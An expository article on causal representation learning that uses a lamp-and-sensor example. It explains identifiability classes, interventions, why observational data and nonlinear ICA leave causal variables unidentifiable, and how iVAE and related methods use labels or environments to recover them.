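# Recovering causal variables from interventional data, and whether they can be trusted as interpretable features

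## What does it mean to recover a causal variable?

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that starts with raw data, such as images or gene-activity counts, and tries to work out the smaller set of quantities that produced the data and how those quantities affect one another. For example, a video of a robot hand pushing boxes consists of millions of pixel values, but a few positions account for most of what happens in it.

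Classical causal inference starts from a table whose columns somebody has already chosen, such as income, dose or blood pressure. Pixels make poor columns because, as Moran and Aragam (2026) observe in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, changing a single pixel rarely means anything, since the background of a picture falls on different pixels in every image. Their other example is genomics, where biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter one gene at a time and then measure many genes in each cell. A group of genes may rise and fall together as one programme, and the programme is then the natural causal variable, although no instrument records it directly.

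Since nobody observes the true variables, a claim to have "recovered" them needs a definition. The learned variables may differ from the true ones in order or units, and some methods leave several of the true variables mixed. Much of the theory specifies which of these differences remain.

### The setting, and a lamp

Let z = (z1, …, zn) be the causal variables, the true and unobserved quantities behind the data. A structural causal model assigns each variable the value z_i := m_i(parents of z_i, u_i), where the parents are its direct causes, m_i is its mechanism, and u_i is a noise term independent of the other noise terms. Arrows from parents to children form a graph without cycles. A mixing function g turns the causal variables into observed data, x = g(z), and the learner is given only x.

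Suppose a camera photographs a lamp standing next to a light sensor with a needle. Z1 is the lamp's brightness and Z2 is the sensor's reading, so the graph is Z1 → Z2: dimming the lamp lowers the reading, while pushing the needle by hand does nothing to the lamp. The simplest equations are

Z1 := U1

Z2 := Z1 + U2

with U1 and U2 independent, each with mean zero and variance 1 (both quantities count as departures from a usual level). The mixing function is everything that lies between the scene and the image file: the optics, the camera angle, the way the lamp also lights up the dial. Pixels near the needle depend on both variables at once.

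Most of the theorems require g to be invertible, meaning that two different states of the scene never give the same image. This requirement fails when the needle is out of frame, and no algorithm could then recover the reading. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, also assume that the number of causal variables is known.

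An encoder f, usually a neural network, maps each image x to the recovered variables ẑ = f(x). Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, describe training such encoders as minimising the sum of a task loss and a weighted penalty. The task loss can be, for example, the error that a decoder makes when it rebuilds the image from ẑ. The penalty is for departing from a causal structure that the researcher assumes, and in their account it distinguishes causal representation learning from ordinary representation learning.

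### Environments and interventions

Photographs taken while nobody touches the equipment are observational data. In the lamp example, the correlation between Z1 and Z2 in these data is about 0.71. An environment is a dataset collected under one fixed set of conditions, so the untouched photographs make up one environment, and each change to the equipment creates another.

A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its parents. For example, someone could disconnect the sensor and drive the needle with a random number generator, so that Z2 := V, with V independent of the lamp. The correlation between Z1 and Z2 then drops to zero, and the distribution of Z1 doesn't change. Fixing the needle at one value is also a perfect intervention. Some writers use "hard" and "perfect" interchangeably, but *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri,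 Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses "hard" only for interventions that fix the value and "perfect" for both kinds.

A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its parents but may not remove the dependence. For example, placing tinted glass over the sensor changes its equation to Z2 := 0.5·Z1 + U2 and lowers the correlation to about 0.45. Using a noisier sensor is also a soft intervention, since it changes only the distribution of U2. The distinction between soft and hard interventions doesn't apply to Z1 because the lamp has no parents in the model. Putting the lamp on a dimmer that increases the variance of Z1 to 4 doesn't change the sensor's equation, but it raises the correlation to about 0.89.

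Comparing environments is informative only if something stays constant between them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that every environment shares the same mixing function and the same mechanisms, apart from those the intervention alters. Bumping the camera between two sessions would violate this assumption. The photographs in one environment are also not paired with those in another. A pair of images showing the same scene before and after an intervention, with all the noise terms held fixed, is counterfactual data, which is richer and much harder to collect.

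The case for using such datasets goes back to *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), which set out the field's programme. It noted that most work on causality took the variables as given, while machine learning extracted representations from raw data without regard for what an intervention would do to them. Schölkopf and colleagues proposed learning the variables themselves, using causal structure as the guide. They start from the principle that a system's mechanisms neither influence nor carry information about one another. For example, altitude has much the same effect on temperature in Austria and Switzerland, even though the two countries have different mixes of altitudes. From this they drew the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that a small change in the data's distribution usually comes from a change in one or a few mechanisms. In the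 lamp model, tinted glass alters a single equation, but if the same scene is described by the sum and the difference of Z1 and Z2, both change. A learner can therefore search for variables in which the differences between environments look sparse. Schölkopf and colleagues hoped this approach would produce representations that separate the factors behind the data, mechanisms that a system could reuse across tasks, and models of the world that support planning. They warned that which variables a method can extract, and how finely, depends on the interventions and shifts available to it. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) still presents the field in these terms, as a way to choose between representations that fit the observations equally well.

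### Identifiability and its classes

Composing the encoder with the mixing function gives a map from the true variables to the recovered ones, ẑ = f(g(z)). If f∘g were the identity, the encoder would return the causal variables exactly. The standard definition is weaker. An encoder f identifies z up to a class of maps 𝒢 if f∘g belongs to 𝒢. A problem consists of the permitted mixing functions, the permitted causal models and the available environments. It is identifiable up to 𝒢 if every encoder that matches the data distribution and respects the assumptions identifies z up to 𝒢. Theorems in the field prove that problems are identifiable in this sense. They assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, so they don't establish whether training on a finite dataset will produce such an encoder.

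For example, a transformation in 𝒢 could replace "brightness" with its cube, with the cube root built into the description of the camera. The photographs would be the same, so no set of photographs can distinguish the two descriptions unless an assumption rules one out. Moran and Aragam define the remaining ambiguities as the transformations of z that a change in the mixing function can offset without leaving the permitted models.

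| Class 𝒢 | Condition on the recovered variables | A possible output for the lamp scene |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | ẑ_j = c_j · z_π(j), with c_j ≠ 0 and π a reordering | (−3·Z2, 0.5·Z1) |
| Elementwise invertible | ẑ_j = ψ_j(z_π(j)), with each ψ_j invertible | (Z2³, exp(Z1)) |
| Block-wise | each recovered block is an invertible function of one true block | with lamp colour as a third variable: two blends of brightness and colour, then Z2³ |
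| Affine | ẑ = Az + b, with A an invertible matrix | (Z1 + Z2, Z1 − Z2) |

If the variables are recovered up to permutation and rescaling, a user only has to work out which coordinate represents the lamp's brightness and set its scale using one photograph with a known non-zero brightness. The encoder then measures brightness in every other photograph. Some theorems also leave an unknown offset, which takes a second labelled photograph to determine.

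Elementwise recovery separates the variables but may distort the scale of each one. The user can still sort photographs by brightness, because a continuous invertible function of one number always rises or always falls, though she must check which. She can also tell that an intervention changed the lamp and left the sensor's equation alone. She cannot use the coordinate to say that one photograph is twice as bright as another, and, as von Kügelgen and colleagues point out, she cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention. She can compute how strongly one variable influences another, because they prove that an information-theoretic measure of that strength keeps its value under any reordering and any elementwise map. They also show that interventional data alone can never remove these ambiguities, because for each intervention on the true variables, an equally sparse one on the transformed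 variables yields the same observations. Narrowing the ambiguity in scale to plain rescaling therefore takes an extra assumption, such as linearity.

Block-wise recovery separates groups of variables from each other, but not the variables within a group. In a scene where the lamp's colour also varies, the user may get a lamp block and a sensor block. She could then build a predictor that ignores the lamp altogether, but not one that ignores only its colour. Li and colleagues call this notion weaker but often more realistic.

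Affine recovery is partial in a different way from elementwise recovery. It allows variables to be mixed, but only linearly, while elementwise recovery allows nonlinear distortion but no mixing, so neither guarantee is stronger than the other. If a user increases the coordinate Z1 + Z2 while holding Z1 − Z2 fixed, the brightness and the reading rise together, and neither coordinate is a causal variable. But she needs few labels to undo the mixing. For two variables, A and b contain six unknown numbers, and three suitably varied photographs with known brightness and reading are enough to determine them. The mixing does not harm prediction by linear regression. Some proofs first show that the encoder is determined up to a linear map, then use interventions to remove that ambiguity. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) defines an intermediate notion, block-affine identification,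 in which the matrix has a block of zeros that keeps some causal variables out of some coordinates. In the best case, one recovered coordinate contains a single causal variable, up to scale and shift.

None of these classes determines what a coordinate represents. Moran and Aragam give the example of principal components, which are well defined but often have no clear interpretation. A person still has to examine what a coordinate does and decide that it represents the lamp.

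### Variables, graph and targets

"The causal representation" can mean the variables, the graph among them, or the intervention targets, which are the variables that each environment altered. Papers in the field often don't distinguish these meanings. In the lecture *Causal Representation Learning*, Magliacane (2026) treats learning the variables and learning the graph as separate tasks, and Moran and Aragam stress that success at one does not imply success at the other. An analyst who has the true values of Z1 and Z2 from photographs taken without interventions still cannot, in general, determine the direction of the arrow between them, because any joint distribution factorises both as p(Z1)·p(Z2 | Z1) and as p(Z2)·p(Z1 | Z2). Knowing that an arrow runs from lamp to sensor is also not enough to compute either quantity from pixels.

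Recovering the targets means, for example, taking three unlabelled folders of photographs and concluding that the second differs from the first in the mechanism of one particular recovered variable. For some purposes, the targets are all that matter. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) looks only for the variables whose mechanisms shifted, because recovering a graph for every environment may be needlessly restrictive or infeasible when environments are few. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) takes the graph as given and solves for the variables.

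The goals are distinct, but a mistake about one can prevent success at another. Von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated 50 two-variable systems in which the first variable causes the second, and fitted a separate model for each choice of graph and intervention targets. Only the models with the right graph and the right targets recovered the variables, with correlations close to one between true and recovered values. Those models also fitted held-out data best in most cases, which suggests a way to choose between models when the true graph and targets are unknown. The observations had only two dimensions, far fewer than a photograph has.

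### Independent components and disentanglement

Two older lines of research also look for hidden variables behind data. Independent component analysis, or ICA, assumes that the hidden variables are statistically independent. When the mixing is linear and the components are non-Gaussian, it recovers them up to permutation and rescaling, the strongest class in the table. With nonlinear mixing, independence alone is not enough. Work on disentanglement, which tries to give each factor of variation its own coordinate, mostly made the same assumption at first. Schölkopf and colleagues describe this assumption as the special case of a causal graph with no arrows. They also explain why one might not want it. A fork and a knife tend to appear together in pictures of tables, but a good representation should treat them as separate objects. Later writers often define disentanglement as elementwise recovery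 up to permutation, without requiring independence. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) still draws a distinction of emphasis, because disentanglement research does not aim to model the causal relations between the variables it extracts.

ICA can fail to recover the hidden variables when they are dependent, as the lamp example shows. If the mixing is linear and the noise terms are non-Gaussian, ICA returns the independent quantities U1 and U2, up to order and scale. U1 is the brightness, Z1, but U2 is the sensor's error, Z2 − Z1, so neither coordinate is the reading, Z2. The map from (Z1, Z2) to (Z1, Z2 − Z1) is affine but not elementwise, so by the definition above ICA has failed to identify the causal variables separately.

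Driving the needle with a random number generator exposes the mistake. If the generator's output V has variance 1, the correlation between Z1 and Z2 − Z1 goes from zero to about −0.71. This reveals the error because a perfect intervention on a true causal variable can remove a dependence on its parents but cannot create one. Making the sensor noisier would not reveal it, because the two coordinates would stay independent.

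## Why is passive observation not enough?

Suppose a learner has unlimited photographs of the lamp and sensor, but only of the two left untouched. Several sets of variables then explain the photographs equally well, and these sets can have different causal graphs.

### Rotated Gaussians

Let S1 and S2 be independent standard Gaussians, each with mean zero and variance 1, and turn the axes by 45 degrees:

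R1 = (S1 − S2)/√2

R2 = (S1 + S2)/√2

Each new variable has mean zero and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, which for jointly Gaussian variables implies independence. R1 and R2 are therefore independent standard Gaussians, like S1 and S2. A scatter plot of either pair is a round cloud with no preferred direction.

An encoder that returns R1 and R2 mixes the two variables, so it reports the state (1, 1) as (0, 1.41). But a learner who takes R1 and R2 to be the true variables can add the reverse rotation to her description of the camera. Her model then gives every possible dataset the same probability as the true model does, so more photographs won't help her tell the two models apart. The same holds for a rotation by any angle, so infinitely many pairs of axes fit the data equally well.

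Statisticians found decades ago that factor analysis, which explains correlated measurements by a few hidden factors, can't determine those factors uniquely. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain why for Gaussian data. The covariances completely determine a zero-mean Gaussian distribution, but n variables have only about n²/2 of them, too few to determine the n² entries of the matrix that mixes the hidden factors into the measurements. They add that many neural generative models also assume Gaussian hidden variables and so have the same problem.

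If the mixing is linear, only Gaussians cause this problem. Let S1 and S2 be uniform between −1 and 1, so their scatter plot is a square. The rotation turns the square into a diamond, and R1 and R2 are no longer independent, because R1 must be close to zero whenever R2 is close to its maximum. Linear ICA relies on the general result, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) restates: if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian.

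### An edge absorbed into the mixing function

Non-Gaussian noise makes the axes recoverable under linear mixing, but it doesn't make the causal graph recoverable. Write the sensor's equation as Z2 = Z1 + e, where e is the sensor's own noise, and let each photograph consist of two pixels, p1 = Z1 and p2 = Z1 + Z2. Substituting the first equation into the last gives p2 = 2·Z1 + e. At least three descriptions produce the same pixels:

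| Causal variables | Graph | Mixing function |
|---|---|---|
| Z1 and Z2, with Z2 = Z1 + e | Z1 → Z2 | p1 = Z1, p2 = Z1 + Z2 |
| Z1 and e | no arrow | p1 = Z1, p2 = 2·Z1 + e |
| e and Z2, with Z1 as the noise in Z2 | e → Z2 | p1 = Z2 − e, p2 = 2·Z2 − e |

The second description, which ICA returns, has no arrow because the mixing function represents that relationship instead. In the third description, the arrow runs from the sensor's noise to its reading, and the lamp's brightness is a noise term.

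The same thing happens in every structural causal model. If we substitute each variable's equation into those of its children, we can write all the causal variables as functions of the noise terms alone, z = h(u). The data are then x = g(h(u)), a mixture of independent noise terms with no arrows between them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this the "spurious ICA solution".

The same rewriting is useful when the causal variables are measured directly. A linear model z = Bz + u, where B holds the strengths of the arrows, implies u = (I − B)z. If the noise u is non-Gaussian, ICA estimates I − B up to the order and scale of its rows, and the absence of cycles determines the order. LiNGAM, a method described by Hyvärinen and colleagues, uses this idea to find the direction of cause and effect in observational data. But if the variables are observed only through an unknown mixing matrix G, ICA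 can estimate only the product M = G(I − B)⁻¹. For any acyclic B, choosing G = M(I − B) reproduces M exactly, so every acyclic graph fits.

### The Darmois construction

If the mixing may be nonlinear, the learner cannot recover even the noise terms. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many ways to turn the data into independent components. These solutions differ by far more than the order and scale of their components. The proof generalises a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For two observed quantities X1 and X2, the construction goes as follows.

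1. Replace X1 by its rank among all observations, y1 = P(X1 ≤ x1). The median value becomes 0.5, for example, and the ranks are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Among the observations that share the same value of X1, rank X2: y2 = P(X2 ≤ x2 | X1 = x1).
3. Within each such group the ranks y2 are again uniform between 0 and 1. Since this holds for every value of X1, knowing y1 doesn't help to predict y2, and the two are independent.
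4. If there are more quantities, rank X3 among the observations that agree on both X1 and X2, and so on.

*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) compares the procedure to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes vectors perpendicular to one another by removing from each the part that earlier vectors account for.

For example, let S1 and S2 be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the learner observe X1 = S1 + S2 and X2 = S2. When the sum is at most 1, the construction gives y1 = (s1 + s2)²/2 and y2 = s2/(s1 + s2), and similar formulas cover larger sums. The state (0.2, 0.6) becomes (0.32, 0.75). Raising S1 to 0.3 with S2 fixed gives (0.41, 0.67), so changing one true variable changes both recovered ones. Yet y1 and y2 are independent and uniform, just as S1 and S2 are, so no statistical test on the recovered values will reveal the error. Linear ICA would have succeeded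 on these data, and recovery fails here only because the encoder is allowed to be nonlinear.

The solution also depends on which measurement the learner processes first, and that choice is arbitrary. A learner might measure the lamp's brightness and the sensor's reading directly, with both Gaussian. If she ranks the brightness first and converts the ranks back to a Gaussian scale, she gets Z1 and e, the solution with the absorbed edge. If she ranks the reading first, she gets (Z1 + e)/√2 and (Z1 − e)/√2, which is the 45-degree rotation of Z1 and e. She could also start with some other function of the two measurements. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that almost anything computed from the data can therefore be mistaken for an independent component.

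Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the construction produces independent components even when the true variables are dependent. Finding independent components in a dataset is therefore no evidence that the world contains them. They also note that, as a result, replacing independence with another fixed distribution for the hidden variables doesn't solve the problem if the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Even a learner who knew the exact joint distribution of brightness and reading couldn't find the two variables in the photographs.

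### Does the problem appear in practice?

Despite these results, research on disentanglement continued for years, mostly with neural networks trained on unlabelled images. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) stated the obstacle as a theorem about disentanglement. Suppose z has at least two coordinates and its density factorises as p(z) = p(z1)·…·p(zd). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere. If one model explains the images using z, another explains them equally well using f(z), so an encoder that is perfectly disentangled with respect to the first model is completely entangled with respect to the second. A method that receives only images cannot determine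 which model is true.

Gresele and colleagues describe a way to construct such functions that extends the rotation trick beyond Gaussians. The method converts each coordinate to a standard Gaussian through its ranks, rotates the result, and converts back. With two uniform variables and a rotation of 45 degrees, the state (0.2, 0.6) becomes (0.22, 0.34), and the variables are still uniformly distributed on the square.

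The theorem concerns arbitrary models, and Locatello and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out success in practice. If real images have a structure that suits the networks people use, training might still tend to find the right variables. The researchers tested this on seven image datasets with known factors, such as an object's shape and position. Four were existing datasets, and three were variants of one of these with random colours, noise or a textured background added.

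Locatello and colleagues tested six versions of the variational autoencoder. This network compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them, while a penalty keeps the numbers close to a fixed distribution. Each version modified the training objective in a way that should encourage separate factors. The researchers used the same architecture for all six, with ten recovered variables, and ran each at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds, which set the random choices in training. In total, they trained more than 12,000 models and scored them with six measures of disentanglement.

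The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the rest to the random seed. A run with a poor setting often beat one with a good setting because it had a luckier seed. This could happen because many solutions fit equally well or because training sometimes gets stuck in poor solutions, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Locatello and colleagues also fixed the range of penalty strengths in advance, so a method might have done better at values outside that range.

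Because results vary widely between runs, a user needs a way to pick out the good ones, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to do so without labels. Label-free quantities, such as the error in rebuilding the images, showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. They also tried choosing the best setting on one dataset, where the true factors were available, and using it on others. When only the seed changed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too. Ties counted as successes, so choosing at random would score at least 50%. Even a setting that transfers well doesn't identify which of the user's 50 runs succeeded.

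Two further results count against the methods. The penalties made the coordinates uncorrelated when the encoder's random noise was included, but users normally discard this noise and keep each coordinate's mean. For all but one of the methods whose correlations Locatello and colleagues plotted, the means generally became more correlated as the penalty grew. Representations with higher disentanglement scores also didn't reliably let a classifier learn from fewer labelled examples, although Locatello and colleagues caution that few of their models were well disentangled. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of the study, adds that different measures sometimes give conflicting results about which representations are disentangled.

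### Extra assumptions or extra data

Recovery therefore requires assumptions or data that rule out the spurious solutions. One option is to restrict the mixing function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that if the mixing of two variables is a conformal (angle-preserving) map, then under some further assumptions only a rotation remains undetermined. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz and colleagues, 2022) also proves an identifiability result for conformal maps. Gresele and colleagues propose a looser restriction, that small changes in different hidden variables move the observations in perpendicular directions, and show that it excludes many of the known counterexamples. Another option is to use an auxiliary label, such as the time of day, that shifts the distributions of the hidden variables, as in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*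 (2018). Time series can also help if each hidden variable depends on its own past, because the true variables must then be independent of each other across moments as well as within each one, and the Darmois construction guarantees only independence within a moment. A second view of the same scene, for example from another camera, adds information if it differs enough from the first, and *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* proves recovery results for this case. Finally, somebody can intervene, and *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) analyses this option.

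## How does iVAE use an observed label to recover variables?

Suppose every photograph is labelled with its session number. If the hidden variables behave differently enough from session to session, this label rules out most of the spurious solutions. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) proved a result of this kind for a common type of neural network in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, and called their method the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE).

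### The ordinary autoencoder and the change to it

The variational autoencoder (VAE) from the previous section has three parts. The prior p(z) is a distribution over the hidden variables that the designer usually fixes in advance, often as a standard Gaussian. The decoder p(x | z) turns hidden values into an image, and the encoder q(z | x) turns an image into a distribution over hidden values. Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the images under the model, but computing it requires a sum over every possible z. Training therefore maximises a lower bound, called the ELBO:

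log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation is high when the decoder rebuilds the image accurately. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, so subtracting it keeps the encoder's output close to the prior.

With any fixed prior p(z), training on this objective runs into the rotation problem from the previous section. Khemakhem and colleagues therefore replace p(z) with p(z | u), where u is an observed label. (This u is unrelated to the noise terms u_i in the structural equations.) The label can be a time segment, an environment, a class, or another measurement, such as the soundtrack that accompanies a video frame.

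An image is x = g(z) + ε, where ε is independent noise and the mixing function g is the same for every label. The prior has the form

p(z | u) = ∏_i [Q_i(z_i) / N_i(u)] · exp(Σ_j T_ij(z_i) · λ_ij(u))

The product over i means that the hidden variables are independent given u. Each variable has k fixed functions T_ij, called sufficient statistics, and k parameters λ_ij(u), which a look-up table or a neural network computes from the label. Q_i doesn't depend on the label, and N_i(u) makes the probabilities add up to one. For a zero-mean Gaussian with variance v, the density is proportional to exp(−z²/2v), so k = 1, T = z² and λ = −1/(2v). If the mean m also varies, k = 2, with T = (z, z²) and λ = (m/v, −1/(2v)).

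The encoder also receives the label, and training maximises

E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x, u) ‖ p(z | u)) = log p(x | u) − KL(q(z | x, u) ‖ p(z | x, u))

The right-hand side shows that the bound equals the log-probability of the image if the encoder's output matches the posterior p(z | x, u), the distribution over hidden values that the model implies for that image and label.

### The theorem and its proof

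Let there be n hidden variables with k parameters each. The theorem assumes that the data come from a model of this form and that four conditions hold:

- The mixing function g is injective (the usual invertibility requirement).
- The characteristic function of the noise (its Fourier transform) is non-zero almost everywhere. Gaussian noise meets this condition.
- The sufficient statistics are differentiable almost everywhere, and no statistic of a variable is a linear combination of its others on any set of positive measure.
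- There are nk + 1 label values u_0, …, u_nk for which the square matrix L, with columns λ(u_1) − λ(u_0), …, λ(u_nk) − λ(u_0), is invertible.

Now take any rival model of the same form that gives the images the same distribution under every label. The theorem states that its hidden variables ẑ satisfy

T(z) = A · T̂(ẑ) + c

where T and T̂ collect the sufficient statistics of the true model and the rival, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector.

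The proof begins by removing the noise. Adding independent noise multiplies the Fourier transform of the image distribution by the noise's characteristic function. Because that function is non-zero almost everywhere, it can be divided out, so the two models must also agree on the distribution of noise-free images.

The next step is to take logarithms. For a noise-free image x = g(z), log p(x | u) contains a term for how much g stretches space near z, the terms log Q_i(z_i) and −log N_i(u), and the sum of the products T_ij(z_i)·λ_ij(u). Subtracting the equation for u_0 from the equation for another label removes the stretching term and the Q_i terms, because neither depends on u. This requires every label to share the same mixing function. The remaining nk equations combine into Lᵀ·T(z) = L̂ᵀ·T̂(ẑ) + constant, where L̂ is the rival's version of L. Multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives the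 result, and the condition on the statistics then implies that A is invertible.

### Two lamps

For example, suppose two lamps have no influence on each other. Their brightnesses Z1 and Z2, again measured as departures from a usual level, are zero-mean Gaussians, and only their variances differ between sessions. Here n = 2 and k = 1, so the theorem needs three sessions.

Let the variances of the two lamps be (1, 1) in session 0, (2, 1) in session 1 and (1, 2) in session 2. The parameter λ = −1/(2v) is −0.5 for variance 1 and −0.25 for variance 2. The columns of L are therefore (0.25, 0) and (0, 0.25), its determinant is 0.0625, and it is invertible. The subtraction in the proof gives

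log p(x | u_1) − log p(x | u_0) = 0.25·Z1² − 0.35

A noise-free photograph with Z1 = 2 is thus about 1.9 times as likely in session 1 as in session 0, and one with Z1 = 0 is about 0.7 times as likely. Every model that fits the data must reproduce these ratios, which depend only on Z1. It must also reproduce the ratios between sessions 2 and 0, which depend only on Z2.

Now let the variances be (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The columns of L become (0.25, 0.25) and (0.33, 0.33), so L is singular and the theorem no longer applies. Recovery does fail here, because both comparisons between sessions depend only on Z1² + Z2² and each session is a round cloud. The rotated axes from the previous section therefore fit all three sessions perfectly. Adding more sessions in which Z1 and Z2 have equal variances would not help.

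With two variables and one parameter each, L is singular exactly when the three points λ(u_0), λ(u_1) and λ(u_2) lie on a straight line. These points contain the reciprocals of the variances, so looking at the variances themselves can be misleading. For example, the variances (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) lie on a line, but L is invertible. Khemakhem and colleagues note that L is invertible with probability one if the parameters vary randomly and independently. With finite data, however, a nearly singular L may be little better than a singular one, because the learner has to estimate very small differences between sessions.

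### How much ambiguity remains

In the lamp example, the theorem alone implies only that Z1² and Z2² are linear combinations of the rival model's squares, plus constants. Further theorems in the same paper reduce A to a reordering of the variables, possibly with some mixing among the statistics of a single variable. Each hidden variable is then recovered separately, up to an invertible function of its own. For k ≥ 2, this requires twice-differentiable sufficient statistics and a mixing function with second-order cross derivatives. For k = 1, it requires non-monotonic sufficient statistics, such as z², and a mixing function with continuous partial derivatives.

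The two-lamp example shows why a non-monotonic statistic helps. Suppose Z1² = a·Ẑ1² + b·Ẑ2² + c with a and b both non-zero. The left side reaches its minimum along the line of states where Z1 = 0. The right side reaches its minimum at a single point if a and b are positive, and has no minimum otherwise. So either a or b must be zero. Because the learner also assumes zero-mean Gaussians, c is zero as well, and each brightness is recovered up to order, scale and sign, the strongest class in the earlier table.

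The rotation problem returns, however, if the hidden variables are Gaussian and only their means change. With equal variances, every session is a round cloud with a different centre. A rotation keeps the clouds round and moves the centres, and the new centres can serve as the rival model's means. L can be invertible in this case, so collecting more sessions doesn't help unless the variances change as well.

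### The original experiments

Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on artificial data that met the theorem's conditions. They divided a time series into 40 segments of 1,000 points each and used the segment number as the label. For each segment, they drew the variances of five hidden variables at random between 0.5 and 3. A four-layer neural network mixed the variables into five observed quantities, and the researchers added a little Gaussian noise. The theorem requires only six segments in this setting.

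iVAE achieved a mean correlation coefficient, the average correlation between matched true and recovered variables, of more than 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two variants from the disentanglement literature failed to recover the variables. The networks were otherwise the same for iVAE and the ordinary VAE, so the advantage came from the label-dependent prior. The ELBO also tracked the accuracy of recovery across different training settings. Locatello and colleagues had found no such label-free guide for the older methods, although their test used images, a harder case than this one.

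The researchers also compared iVAE with time-contrastive learning, a 2016 method that trains a classifier to predict which segment a data point came from and takes the recovered variables from the classifier's last hidden layer. iVAE did slightly better on data like those above, and much better when one observed quantity had a very different mean in each segment. In that case, the classifier could identify the segment without separating the hidden variables, so it didn't learn to separate them, but iVAE still recovered them.

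Khemakhem and colleagues originally stated that the theorem also covered discrete observations, but they later found an error in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim. iVAE did outperform an ordinary VAE in their discrete simulations. Gene-activity counts are discrete, so the theorem as it stands doesn't apply to them directly.

### An arrow between the variables

The lamps in the example do not influence each other. In the original scene, however, the lamp drives the sensor, Z2 = Z1 + e, so a brighter lamp still goes with a higher reading within any one session. The two remain dependent even when the session is known, so iVAE's prior cannot describe them. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* that a causal link between the hidden variables directly violates the central assumption of this whole family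 of methods. iVAE does allow dependence that the label explains. For example, two unconnected lamps that are both brighter in the evening sessions are correlated in the pooled photographs but independent within each session.

The theorem can guarantee that iVAE recovers the wrong variables. Suppose the sessions change only the variances of the brightness Z1 and the sensor's noise e, to (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) as before. Z1 and e are independent in every session, and a single fixed function turns them into pixels, so they meet all the conditions. The theorem therefore guarantees that iVAE converges to Z1 and e, which is the "spurious ICA solution" again. The prior has no arrows between variables, so the output contains no causal graph.

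Tinted glass over the sensor, by contrast, changes the strength of the arrow, so the function from Z1 and e to the pixels differs between sessions. This breaks the assumption of a shared mixing function. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, prove that if the true graph contains an arrow and the environments vary enough, no set of components that are independent within each environment can fit the data. In principle, a poor fit could therefore reveal that the model is missing an arrow, but a badly trained network would also fit poorly.

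Khemakhem and colleagues used iVAE to look for causal graphs among variables that had already been measured. They took brain scans of one man on 84 days, used the day as the label, and recovered the noise terms behind the activity of six brain regions. They then found the directions of the arrows by testing whether the noise terms were independent of the measured activity. Two of the arrows were anatomically impossible as direct connections, though both could be explained as indirect effects. Like LiNGAM, this procedure works only on measured variables, so it cannot find the arrow between the lamp and the sensor from photographs.

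### Priors that allow dependence

Zhang and colleagues replace the independent prior with one in which hidden variables can cause each other. Their method needs no labelled interventions, only environments in which the causal mechanisms change, but it requires more environments and gives a weaker guarantee. The number required depends on the Markov network, an undirected graph that links two variables if they remain dependent once all the others are known. With n variables and m links, the method needs at least 2n + m + 1 sufficiently different environments, or six for the lamp and sensor. Among all the models that fit, the learner must choose one whose network has the fewest links.

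Under these conditions, the learner recovers the network up to the names of the variables, but not the directions of the arrows. Each recovered variable is a function of one true variable and possibly some of its neighbours. Only a neighbour linked to all of the variable's other neighbours can be mixed in. In the two-variable scene, this condition excludes nothing, so the brightness and the reading may stay mixed. If we add a buzzer that responds to the sensor, the network becomes a chain from lamp to sensor to buzzer. The sensor's two neighbours aren't linked to each other, so its reading is recovered on its own, though the recovered brightness may still contain some of the reading.

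Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on simulated systems of four variables, and in most cases their plots show a strong one-to-one relation between the true and recovered variables. Counting the links in the network is hard to build into training, so they instead penalised the number of arrows in the model, a substitute that the theorem doesn't cover.

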